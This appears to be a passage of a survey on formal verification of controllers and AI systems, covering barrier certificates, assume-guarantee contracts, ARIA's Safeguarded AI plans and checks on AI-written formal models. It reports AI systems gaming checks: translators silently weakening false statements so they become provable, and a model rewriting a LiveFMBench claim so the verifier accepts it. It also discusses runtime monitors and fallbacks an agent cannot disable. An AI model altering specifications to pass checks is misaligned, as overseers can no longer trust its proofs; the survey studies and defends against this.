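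Rare states cause particular trouble when someone uses the learned world model to improve the controller. *Deep SPI* (Delgrange, Avalos and Röpke, 2025) gives an example in which the old controller almost never enters a certain region. The world model wrongly predicts a reward of 20 there, although the real rewards are negative, and this mistake barely raises the average error. The controller that is optimal in the world model goes straight to that region.

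They address this by changing the controller only a little at a time. They prove a bound on the gap between the controller's score in the world model and its real score, provided that no action becomes more than 1/γ times as likely as before. If γ is 0.99, an action can become only about 1% more likely. The algorithm they tested discourages larger changes but doesn't rule them out. It beat two comparable methods on 57 Atari games, but a variant that learned from runs imagined in the world model had a lower median score than either. The theorem also concerns average scores, which can be high even if the controller occasionally does something disastrous.

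*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) builds a research programme on these results. Agents would keep a reusable world model, measure its error in each region as they act, and let a verifier rule out plans that depend on poorly known regions. Suppose a warehouse delivery robot has trained mostly in the main corridor and then discovers a shortcut. The world model predicts that the shortcut is safe but has no data on the forklifts that drive there, so the verifier should mark the route as uncertified. In an unfamiliar place, a language model could also write a small world model as a program and correct it using counterexamples from a model checker.

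This is a vision paper without experiments, and Delgrange acknowledges that current error estimates are conservative and often assume that the data never change. The uncertified label seems the most practical part, because a record of where the data came from would be useful even with loose bounds. However, the label does not show how to collect data about forklifts safely.

Other researchers keep the grid and look for bounds that hold throughout every cell. *DARSY* (Badings and Gracia, 2026) presents a tool that needs only a simulator and a Lipschitz constant, the same kind of limit that Nazeri and colleagues assume. The tool builds an interval Markov decision process from samples and returns a controller with a lower bound on its probability of success. *Non-parametric Formal Synthesis of Unknown Stochastic Systems* (2026) also estimates the Lipschitz constant from data, but its guarantees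 are asymptotic, meaning they hold in the limit as the amount of data grows. For now, informative bounds are available only for systems with a few variables, while learned abstractions handle more variables but give bounds that are barely informative.

### Replacing cells with a certificate

*Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026), a survey, calls the assumption that a discrete abstraction can describe the environment faithfully "burdensome and unrealistic in most cases". A certificate avoids this assumption. For safety, the usual kind is a barrier function B, which gives every state a number and meets three conditions:

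1. B is above 0 in every starting state.
2. B is 0 or less in every unsafe state.
3. If B is above 0 in some state, it is above 0 in every state that can come next.

By conditions 1 and 3, B stays above 0 for the whole run, and by condition 2 the system never reaches an unsafe state.

For the braking vehicle with correct readings, B(d) = d − 1 works from any start above 1 metre. Condition 1 holds because d starts above 1. Condition 2 holds because d is 0 or less in a collision, so B is at most −1. Condition 3 holds in both possible cases. If d is above 3, the vehicle moves 2 metres and d is still above 1. If d is above 1 but no more than 3, the vehicle stays where it is. This proves that the vehicle always stays more than a metre from the obstacle.

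The certificate depends on the details of the formal model. If readings can be off by half a metre, the vehicle might read 3.3 metres when the true distance is 2.8 and move to 0.8, which breaks condition 3. B(d) = d − 0.5 still works as a certificate in that case.

#### The learner and the checker

For a complicated system, nobody can guess B. Abate describes a loop that trains a network to be the certificate. A learner adjusts the network until it meets the conditions at a finite set of sample states. A checker then searches for a violation anywhere in the state space, using a solver that can determine whether any numbers satisfy a set of formulas. For the braking vehicle with correct readings and a start at least 5 metres away, the loop might go like this:

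1. The learner has samples at 5 and 10 metres and proposes B(d) = d − 2, which meets the conditions at both.
2. The checker finds a violation at 3.5 metres. B is 1.5 there, but the vehicle moves to 1.5 metres, where B is −0.5.
3. The learner adds 3.5 metres to its samples and proposes B(d) = d − 1.
4. The checker finds no violation, so the proof is complete.

The learner's mistakes don't affect the final proof, which depends only on the checker and the formal model. The learner can also train the controller and the certificate together, so that it finds a controller that has a proof.

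Bounding the probability of reaching an unsafe state requires a different condition. Let V be a function of the state that is never negative, is at least 1 in every unsafe state, and never rises on average from one step to the next. The probability of ever reaching an unsafe state is then at most the value of V in the starting state. In the original five-state example, V could be 1 for Collided, 0.05 for Fog, 0.02 for Sun and Cloud, and 0 for Stopped. From Sun, the average of V after one step is 0.7 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.019, which is below 0.02. From Fog, it is 0.79 × 0.05 + 0.01 = 0.0495, which is below 0.05. This proves, without solving for the exact probabilities, that the risk from Sun is at most 2%, close to the true 1.6%.

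Abate reports no experiments, so the paper doesn't show how large a system the loop can handle. One hint is that the networks in the safety-certificate problems at the 2026 competition for network verifiers had at most 4,000 parameters. A certificate can be found with the methods that made network training successful, but checking it requires network verification, which is NP-complete. Abate mentions work that replaces the solver with a statistical guarantee calculated from the training samples. This should scale better, but the guarantee no longer covers every state.

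#### When to use which

Abate advises using finite abstractions only when appropriate, because the algorithms that build them either take a long time to produce a small one or quickly produce a huge one. A certificate avoids the grid, but it proves only the property its conditions were designed for, and if no certificate is found, the system may still be safe. Once built, a finite abstraction can answer many questions, including complicated ones about the order of events. It therefore suits systems with few variables and many requirements, while a certificate suits systems with many variables and one simple requirement.

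Neither removes the need for a world model. The checker in Abate's loop requires a complete model of the system's dynamics, so a certificate computed for a vehicle with perfect brakes is as misleading on a wet road as a grid built on the same assumption.

### Building the proof from parts

Both methods get harder as a system grows. A pair of components with 1,000 states each has a million combined states, and a certificate for the pair has to cover all of them. Contracts let engineers verify each component separately.

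Suppose the braking vehicle consists of two components:

| Component | Assumes | Guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Drive unit | The road slopes by at most 5% | Each move covers at most 2 metres |
| Braking controller, with correct readings | Each move covers at most 2 metres | The vehicle stays more than 1 metre from the obstacle |

The proof that the drive unit meets its contract doesn't involve obstacles, and the proof that the controller meets its contract doesn't involve motors. The last step is to check that the drive unit guarantees what the controller assumes. It does, so the whole vehicle is safe on any road that slopes by at most 5%, if it starts more than 1 metre from any obstacle. Someone who replaces the motor has to redo only the drive unit's proof.

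Real components usually affect each other in both directions. The drive unit might also rely on the controller not to brake so often that something overheats. Showing that each component is safe if the other is doesn't by itself prove that either is safe, because both could fail together. The argument works if each guarantee depends only on its component's current state and both components start out safe. If both are safe at one step, both guarantees hold at that step, so both assumptions hold too, and both components are safe at the next step.

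Finding the contracts is the hard part. The drive unit could meet a 4-metre limit on each move more easily, but that limit would not help the controller, because a move from just above 3 metres could then hit the obstacle. Ghasemi, Sadraddini and Belta (2020), in *Compositional Synthesis via a Convex Parameterization of Assume-Guarantee Contracts*, say that designing contracts is much harder than using given ones, especially when the reasoning is circular. Their method searches for contracts automatically, but only for linear systems whose components affect each other weakly.

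#### Composing Lyapunov functions

*Compositionality of Lyapunov functions via assume-guarantee reasoning* (Capucci and Myers, 2026) uses category theory, the mathematics of how structures fit together, to state the rules for contracts once for many kinds of formal model. Under one rule, components with valid contracts and compatible connections form a system with a valid contract. Under another, a contract for a simpler formal model carries over to any system that the model simulates. This second rule generalizes the preservation argument for sound abstractions. The framework covers step-by-step systems with or without probabilities, and a version of it covers differential equations.

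For differential equations, the certificate is a Lyapunov function, a kind of energy that is zero only at the state where the system should settle. Suppose x is the error in a vehicle's speed and y is the error in its distance from the car ahead. Both die away unless something disturbs them. A disturbance w, such as wind, affects the speed, and the speed error affects the distance:

rate of change of x = −x + w

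rate of change of y = −y + x

We can take x² as the energy of the first component and y² as the energy of the second. Then x² changes at a rate of at most w² − x², and y² at a rate of at most x² − y². Each component therefore settles down if its input does.

Adding twice the first energy to the second combines these results. The sum, 2x² + y², changes at a rate of at most 2w² − x² − y², so without wind it falls until both errors are zero. If the first energy is counted only once, the x² terms cancel and the bound becomes w² − y², which doesn't show that a speed error ever dies away.

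Capucci and Myers give the name "slack" to the quantity that keeps track of this. Each connection uses some slack, and the combined proof is valid only if enough remains. Control theorists already knew that such systems can be connected in a chain. Capucci and Myers add a rule for tracking slack that also applies to other arrangements. They leave practical tools to future work, so nobody has yet shown how much slack remains in a system with hundreds of parts.

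### One language for all formal models?

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funded the work by Capucci and Myers. In the May 2026 thesis of its Safeguarded AI programme, Ammann sets out a plan to make such combinations routine. The programme aims to create a common language in which people and AI agents can write and connect formal models of any kind. The models could be discrete or continuous, and could use exact probabilities, ranges of probabilities, or no probabilities at all. Specialised languages would still exist within the common one.

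The programme has also moved £18 million from machine learning to tooling, which includes this language, the software for storing and checking proofs, and ways for people to inspect them. The money was meant for adapting AI models to the work, but general AI advanced faster than the programme had expected. This looks like a good decision, because AI companies are improving proof search anyway and few of them have a reason to pay for a shared modelling language.

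The case for one language is that real systems combine different kinds of formal model, and mistakes can go unnoticed where these meet. Suppose one team proves that a camera misses an obstacle in at most 0.1% of images, and another proves that a vehicle is safe if the camera never misses four times in a row. The first result doesn't guarantee the condition that the second requires. If misses are independent, the chance of four in a row somewhere in 1,000 images is about one in a billion. If they are not, the first result guarantees only that the chance is at most 25%. A common language would force the teams to state whether they assume independence. It would also save effort, because translating directly between ten languages in both directions takes 90 translators, while translating through a common language takes only 20.

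The case for separate languages is that each is useful because of what it leaves out. Linear systems and finite Markov chains have fast algorithms because they exclude harder systems. A language that can express any hybrid system can also express those for which no algorithm can determine whether they reach a bad state. Ammann hopes to repeat the success of the relational model of databases, which Edgar Codd proposed in 1970 and which led to the query language SQL. But Codd's model succeeded partly because it was so restricted. Queries in the original model always finish, and software can rearrange them to run faster. A mistake in a shared definition could also affect every proof that uses it, because the definition becomes part of each proof's trusted base.

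Using a common language for the connections between components, and specialised languages and tools inside each component, would keep most of the advantages of both. Ammann's plan allows for this. Whether it works will depend on how reliably the software identifies components that belong to an easy class and passes them to the right tool.

The programme's first applications are in cybersecurity. Ammann points to an earlier American military programme in which verified components, including the seL4 kernel, withstood sustained attacks by security testers on real systems, one of them a manned helicopter. Cybersecurity is an urgent and sensible place to start, since AI is making attacks easier and a program's own code supplies most of the formal model. But because the code supplies so much of the model, these applications will hardly test the common language. Verifying a file-reading library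 doesn't require a model of weather, tyres or pedestrians, so success with software would be weak evidence that the same approach can handle a power grid, which is also on Ammann's list.

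## How can a formal model be checked against the system it stands for?

Someone has to check that an abstraction matches the system, however it was found. AI has made proofs take much less work, as Anthropic's project on 123 software libraries showed, so this check is now a larger share of the total. According to slides from Lean (2026), the computer scientist Ilya Sergey used Claude to verify a safety checker for the programming language Move in 27 working days, instead of an estimated five to six months. The cryptography company Succinct reports in *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* that writing the trusted base was harder than writing the proofs.

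The check can be easy when a correct formal version already exists to compare against. When Anthropic's agents wrote a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, a program confirmed that the statement they had proved matched the one in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics. But no library contains the correct formal model of a city street or an office assistant.

### How faithful are formal models written by AI?

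*SysMoBench* (2025) is a test of whether AI can write formal models of real software in TLA+, a language that companies such as Amazon and Microsoft use to describe systems with many parts running at once. An AI system gets the source code of one of eleven programs and has to produce a formal model of it. A 2026 article from SIGOPS, a society for operating-systems researchers, gives newer results for leading language models:

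| What the test checks | Score |
|---|---|
| The formal model is valid TLA+ | Near 100% for most |
| A model checker can run it | 30% to 92% |
| Its steps match recorded steps of the real program | About 46% on average |
| It has the safety and progress properties it should have | About 41% on average |

Claude had earlier been asked to write a formal model of Etcd, a database that uses the Raft algorithm to keep copies of its data consistent on several computers. The result looked polished and ran without errors, but it was essentially the model from the appendix of the original Raft paper and had very little to do with how Etcd works.

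Two mistakes in Claude Sonnet's formal model of ZooKeeper, another such system, show how this matters for a proof. ZooKeeper's computers elect a leader, and when one of them changes its vote, the new vote replaces the old one. The formal model kept both votes. An over-approximation would include the right state along with extra ones, but this model has only the wrong state, so the real step has no match. The model also rejected messages from a later election round than the computer's own. The real program catches up to the later round and then processes the message, which happens in every election. Both mistakes break condition 2 for a sound abstraction, so a safety proof about this formal model would not carry over to ZooKeeper.

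These scores are for language models that write the formal model directly. Agents do much better. Specula, the same team's TLA+ agent, gets full marks for matching recorded steps and for satisfying the required properties. This is impressive, though the team built both the agent and the test. A blog review, also titled *SysMoBench* (2026), notes that most of the distributed systems in the test are variations on one problem, getting computers to agree. The matching score also covers only the steps that somebody recorded.

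### Specifications that become easier to prove

An AI system can also make a proof succeed by changing the statement. Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *FaithformBench* with 12,784 steps from correct mathematical arguments. They changed each step to make it false, then asked AI systems to translate both versions into Lean. One correct step was "3^x = 5, so 3^(x+2) = 45". In the false version, 45 became 51. A system called Kimina made x a real number when it translated the correct version, but a natural number when it translated the false one. No natural number satisfies 3^x = 5, and anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false claim became provable.

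Cornish and colleagues call this silent correction. All four specialised translators they tested did it often, and on the three harder sets of problems, the system that translated correct statements best did it most. Four general-purpose language models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2, did it much less. In *LeanSide* (2026), a tutoring system for proofs, experts judged the translations unfaithful for 18 of 1,038 correct steps and 22 of 117 incorrect ones. Many of these errors arose when the system repaired students' small slips. A translator that does the same could turn "the vehicle never collides", which is false for a vehicle with a faulty braking rule, into "the vehicle never collides if it starts with d below zero and above 3".

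A specification can also copy the errors of the program it is supposed to test. In *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave three language models 903 faulty programs with plain-English descriptions of what each program should do. The team didn't tell the models that the programs were faulty, and ran them with their reasoning modes off. Each model wrote a faithful specification for about a quarter of the programs. The true figure for GPT-5.5 may be higher, because the team couldn't classify 303 of its specifications. A verifier accepted 33 of the faulty programs as meeting GPT-5.5's specifications, and 27 of those specifications had copied the program's error.

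Successful verification is a poor way to choose between specifications. One of the team's correct programs counts the cells in a diamond pattern with the formula 2n(n − 1) + 1. When GPT-5.5 saw only the code, it wrote a specification that repeated the formula and so added nothing to the code, and the verifier accepted it immediately. When GPT-5.5 also saw the description, it defined the diamond layer by layer, which is closer to the description, but the verifier couldn't complete the proof.

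The newest language models are much better than earlier ones at translating mathematics into Lean. *Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela et al., 2026) tested translation on 227 university-level statements. An agent built on GPT-5.2 produced valid Lean for 87.2% of them, but two language models acting as judges accepted only 57.7% of the 227 as faithful. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 produced valid Lean for 94.3% and 96.0% without any tools, and one judge accepted 83.3% for each. That judge rejected 54 valid translations from the two models, but a closer review found real errors in only four of them.

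Claude Opus 5.5 did part of that review, and nobody reviewed the accepted translations, so the true error rate is uncertain. The textbooks were also public, so both language models may have seen the statements in training. The improvement still seems large, but it may not carry over fully to formal models of systems, because textbooks usually state a theorem's assumptions near the theorem, while nobody has written down everything that matters about a street.

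### Checks before a system goes into use

Suppose the braking vehicle's software reuses the last reading when an image is missing, but an AI-written formal model leaves out this rule. All readings are otherwise correct. The vehicle reads a distance of 3.5 metres to the obstacle and moves to 1.5 metres away. If the next image is missing, the software uses the reading of 3.5 metres again, and the vehicle moves another 2 metres and hits the obstacle. The formal model has no missing images, so a proof that the vehicle never collides still succeeds.

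#### Translating the code mechanically

A translator that applies a fixed rule to each part of a programming language would have included the missing-image rule. Microsoft's *Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code* describes this approach for encryption software. The tool Aeneas translates Rust programs into Lean, and people and AI agents then prove that the result implements the published standard. A mistake in a translation rule could affect many programs, but correcting the rule fixes the mistake in all of them.

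The translator becomes part of the trusted base unless someone verifies it too. The translation also covers only the code, so it can't show that the brakes are weaker than the formal model assumes. The resulting model is as detailed as the program, so a large program may produce a model far too detailed for a model checker.

#### Proving that the simple formal model matches the detailed one

A refinement proof can connect the translated code to a simpler formal model by showing that every step of the code has a matching step in the model. Moon and Varshney's proof about agent software took this form. Here the proof would fail because the model has no match for the code's step from 1.5 metres into the obstacle, and that failure would lead engineers to the missing rule.

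A refinement proof can be valid even though the system is unsafe, if the mapping h from system states to model states is wrong. Suppose h sets d to the distance between the obstacle and the camera, which sits 1.5 metres behind the front bumper. A vehicle that stops with its camera 1.2 metres from the obstacle has already hit it, but h maps this to a safe state. A refinement proof for the physical parts of the system also requires first writing another formal model of them.

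#### Running both on the same inputs

Conformance testing needs only recordings of a real program. *SysMoBench* cuts these into single steps, each with a state before, an action and a state after, and checks whether the formal model allows each step. This tests condition 2 directly, and a failure shows exactly which step the formal model gets wrong. *Code conformance yet again, this time with SMT*, a post on a TLA+ mailing list, describes an interactive method in which the formal model supplies inputs to the program, and the program's outputs go back into the formal model to help determine what to try next.

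Testing cannot check behaviour that never occurs during the tests. The vehicle's reuse of a reading is harmful only if the missing image is the first one it would have taken within 3 metres of the obstacle. If one image in 10,000 goes missing, 1,000 test approaches have only about a 10% chance of including this case. In one *SysMoBench* run, a certain way of locking data never occurred, so the test could not check it. A formal model may also leave out information needed for the comparison. If it records only the length of a log and its last entry, for example, nobody can check a step that depends on an entry in the middle.

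Recordings can at least support a statistical claim. If 10,000 independently sampled steps all match, the 95% upper limit on the rate of unmatched steps is about 0.03%. At that rate, the (1 − ε)ⁿ bound gives a guarantee of only about 74% for 1,000 steps. The limit also assumes that the sampled steps are independent, which successive steps from one recording rarely are.

#### Testing for empty specifications

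A proof can succeed because the specification requires nothing. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) uses the theorem that a continuous function on a closed, bounded, nonempty set of numbers has a maximum, meaning that some x has a value at least as large as that of every y. If a translator reverses the order, the statement becomes "for every y, some x has a value at least as large". This is trivially true, since x can be y itself. Four tests can expose such problems:

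1. Find an example that satisfies all the assumptions. If there is none, as with 3^x = 5 in the natural numbers, the theorem is empty.
2. Remove the assumptions and try the proof again. The reversed theorem is still provable, which is a strong hint that something is wrong.
3. Break the system on purpose, for instance by making the vehicle ignore its readings. If the proof still succeeds, the specification is too weak.
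4. Try the specification on known good and bad behaviour. It should accept the first and reject the second.

*Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) automated the fourth test for 581 programming problems. It turned AI-written specifications into runnable code and tried them on correct and incorrect answers. The test inputs included some that human competitors had devised to break each other's programs. Gemini 3.1 Pro's specifications passed on 77.8% of the problems, and those of the other leading language models passed on 51% to 58%. Specifications typically failed because they left out a condition on the input or accepted a wrong answer. For example, if the task is to find the *first* place where a number appears in a list, a specification that accepts any place where it appears is too weak.

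These tests would not catch the misplaced camera, because the specification "d stays above zero" isn't empty and a proof of it fails if the vehicle ignores its readings. The problem is that d is the wrong distance. The tests also don't help if an AI system changes the statement after it has passed them. In *LiveFMBench* (2026), a language model had to prove that every number in a list was 0, but it rewrote the claim to allow 1 as well, and the verifier accepted the result. A program that compares the final statement with the approved one, as in the Fermat project, prevents this.

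#### Reading the formal model

People therefore have to read the definitions and the specification, though not the proofs. Succinct found that putting each theorem in English next to its Lean version made this much easier. Reviewers still miss errors. One translation that Zhang and colleagues studied concerns sets of matrices that contain the inverse of each member. Mathlib defines the inverse of a non-invertible matrix as zero, which makes the translated statement false. Three reviewers scored the translation 10, 5 and 2 out of 10.

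Omissions are particularly hard to notice because everything on the page may look correct. *Theory-Scale Auto-Formalization of Logic for Computer Science* (2026) describes agents translating a textbook into Lean. One agent overlooked a condition at the end of a long definition, and earlier checks missed the omission. During a later proof, an agent repeatedly got stuck and couldn't tell whether the proof was hard or the definition was wrong. In other cases, agents worked around a faulty definition instead of correcting it, until everything built on it had to be discarded.

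The amount of material is also a problem. Keles notes that people trusted the specifications of seL4 and the CompCert compiler because experts had reviewed them and built on them for years. He guesses that AI has since increased the volume of "formally verified" software a thousandfold. Language models can help with reviewing, but the one Agarwal and colleagues tried missed 26% of the failures their tests caught. False alarms matter too. Suppose a judge wrongly rejects 10% of good translations and wrongly accepts 10% of bad ones. Zhang and colleagues calculate that 79% of its rejections are justified if 30% of translations are bad, but only 8% are justified if 1% of translations are bad. As AI-written formal models improve, human reviewers may spend most of their time on false alarms.

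### Checks while the system is running

Earlier checks will miss some mistakes, so engineers can also compare the formal model with the real system during operation. Suppose the formal model assumes that each move covers 2 metres and that readings are within half a metre of the truth. After a move, the reading should then be between 1 and 3 metres lower than before. If it falls by 3.4 metres, at least one of the assumptions is false. Stefan Mitsch and André Platzer's ModelPlex method derives such conditions from a verified formal model and proves that any observed step meeting them is possible in that model.

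A monitor can compare the model only with sensor readings, so it can miss a fault in the sensor. Suppose a fault adds 2 metres to every distance reading. The vehicle's true distances from the obstacle are 7.5, 5.5, 3.5 and 1.5 metres, but the readings are 9.5, 7.5, 5.5 and 3.5. The readings still fall by 2 metres each time, so the monitor finds nothing wrong before the vehicle hits the obstacle. Detecting this fault requires a second, independent measurement of distance, such as one from radar.

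#### Handing over to a simpler controller

When the monitor finds a disagreement, it can hand control to a simpler controller that engineers have verified separately. This is called the Simplex architecture. In a vehicle, the simpler controller might just brake. Detecting faults quickly without constant false alarms is difficult.

Suppose a monitor makes ten checks per second, and sensor noise causes a harmless disagreement in 1% of them. If one disagreement triggers a handover, the vehicle will brake for no reason about every 10 seconds. If the monitor waits for three disagreements in a row, this happens about once every 28 hours, provided the disagreements are independent.

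Waiting delays the response to real faults. Suppose each check has a 90% chance of failing in thick fog, again independently. The monitor then detects the fog within three checks 73% of the time and within five checks 87%. Allowing half a second for detection and 0.2 seconds for the handover gives a total delay of 0.7 seconds.

A vehicle travelling at 10 m/s whose simple controller brakes at 4 m/s² would stop in 12.5 metres if there were no delay. But the faulty controller might accelerate at 2 m/s² during the delay. The vehicle would then cover about 7.5 metres, reach 11.4 m/s, and need another 16.2 metres to stop. If detection takes no more than half a second, the handover is certain to come in time only when the obstacle is more than 23.7 metres away as the fault begins. Detection takes longer in about one case in eight, and then even this distance may not be enough.

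More generally, let S be the set of states from which the simple controller provably keeps the system safe. Between the start of the fault and the handover, the system must not be able to cause harm or leave S. The proof of this can't rely on the original formal model, because the fault means that the model may be wrong. It has to use a weaker assumption that still holds, such as a limit on how fast the motor can accelerate the vehicle.

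The simple controller's proof must also hold under the conditions that caused the disagreement. If ice reduces braking from 4 to 1 m/s², the monitor may well detect that the vehicle isn't slowing as predicted. But the simple controller then needs 50 metres instead of 12.5 to stop from 10 m/s. If its proof assumed a dry road, that proof doesn't apply either, and the handover doesn't restore the safety guarantee.

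For an agent such as the office assistant, the simplest fallback is to stop and ask a person. This works only if the monitor checks each action before it happens, because nobody can take back an email containing private invoices. The agent must also be unable to switch off or change the monitor. Stopping isn't always safe. If the assistant has cancelled a customer's old insurance but not yet bought the new policy, a verified fallback would have to finish the purchase or restore the old cover.
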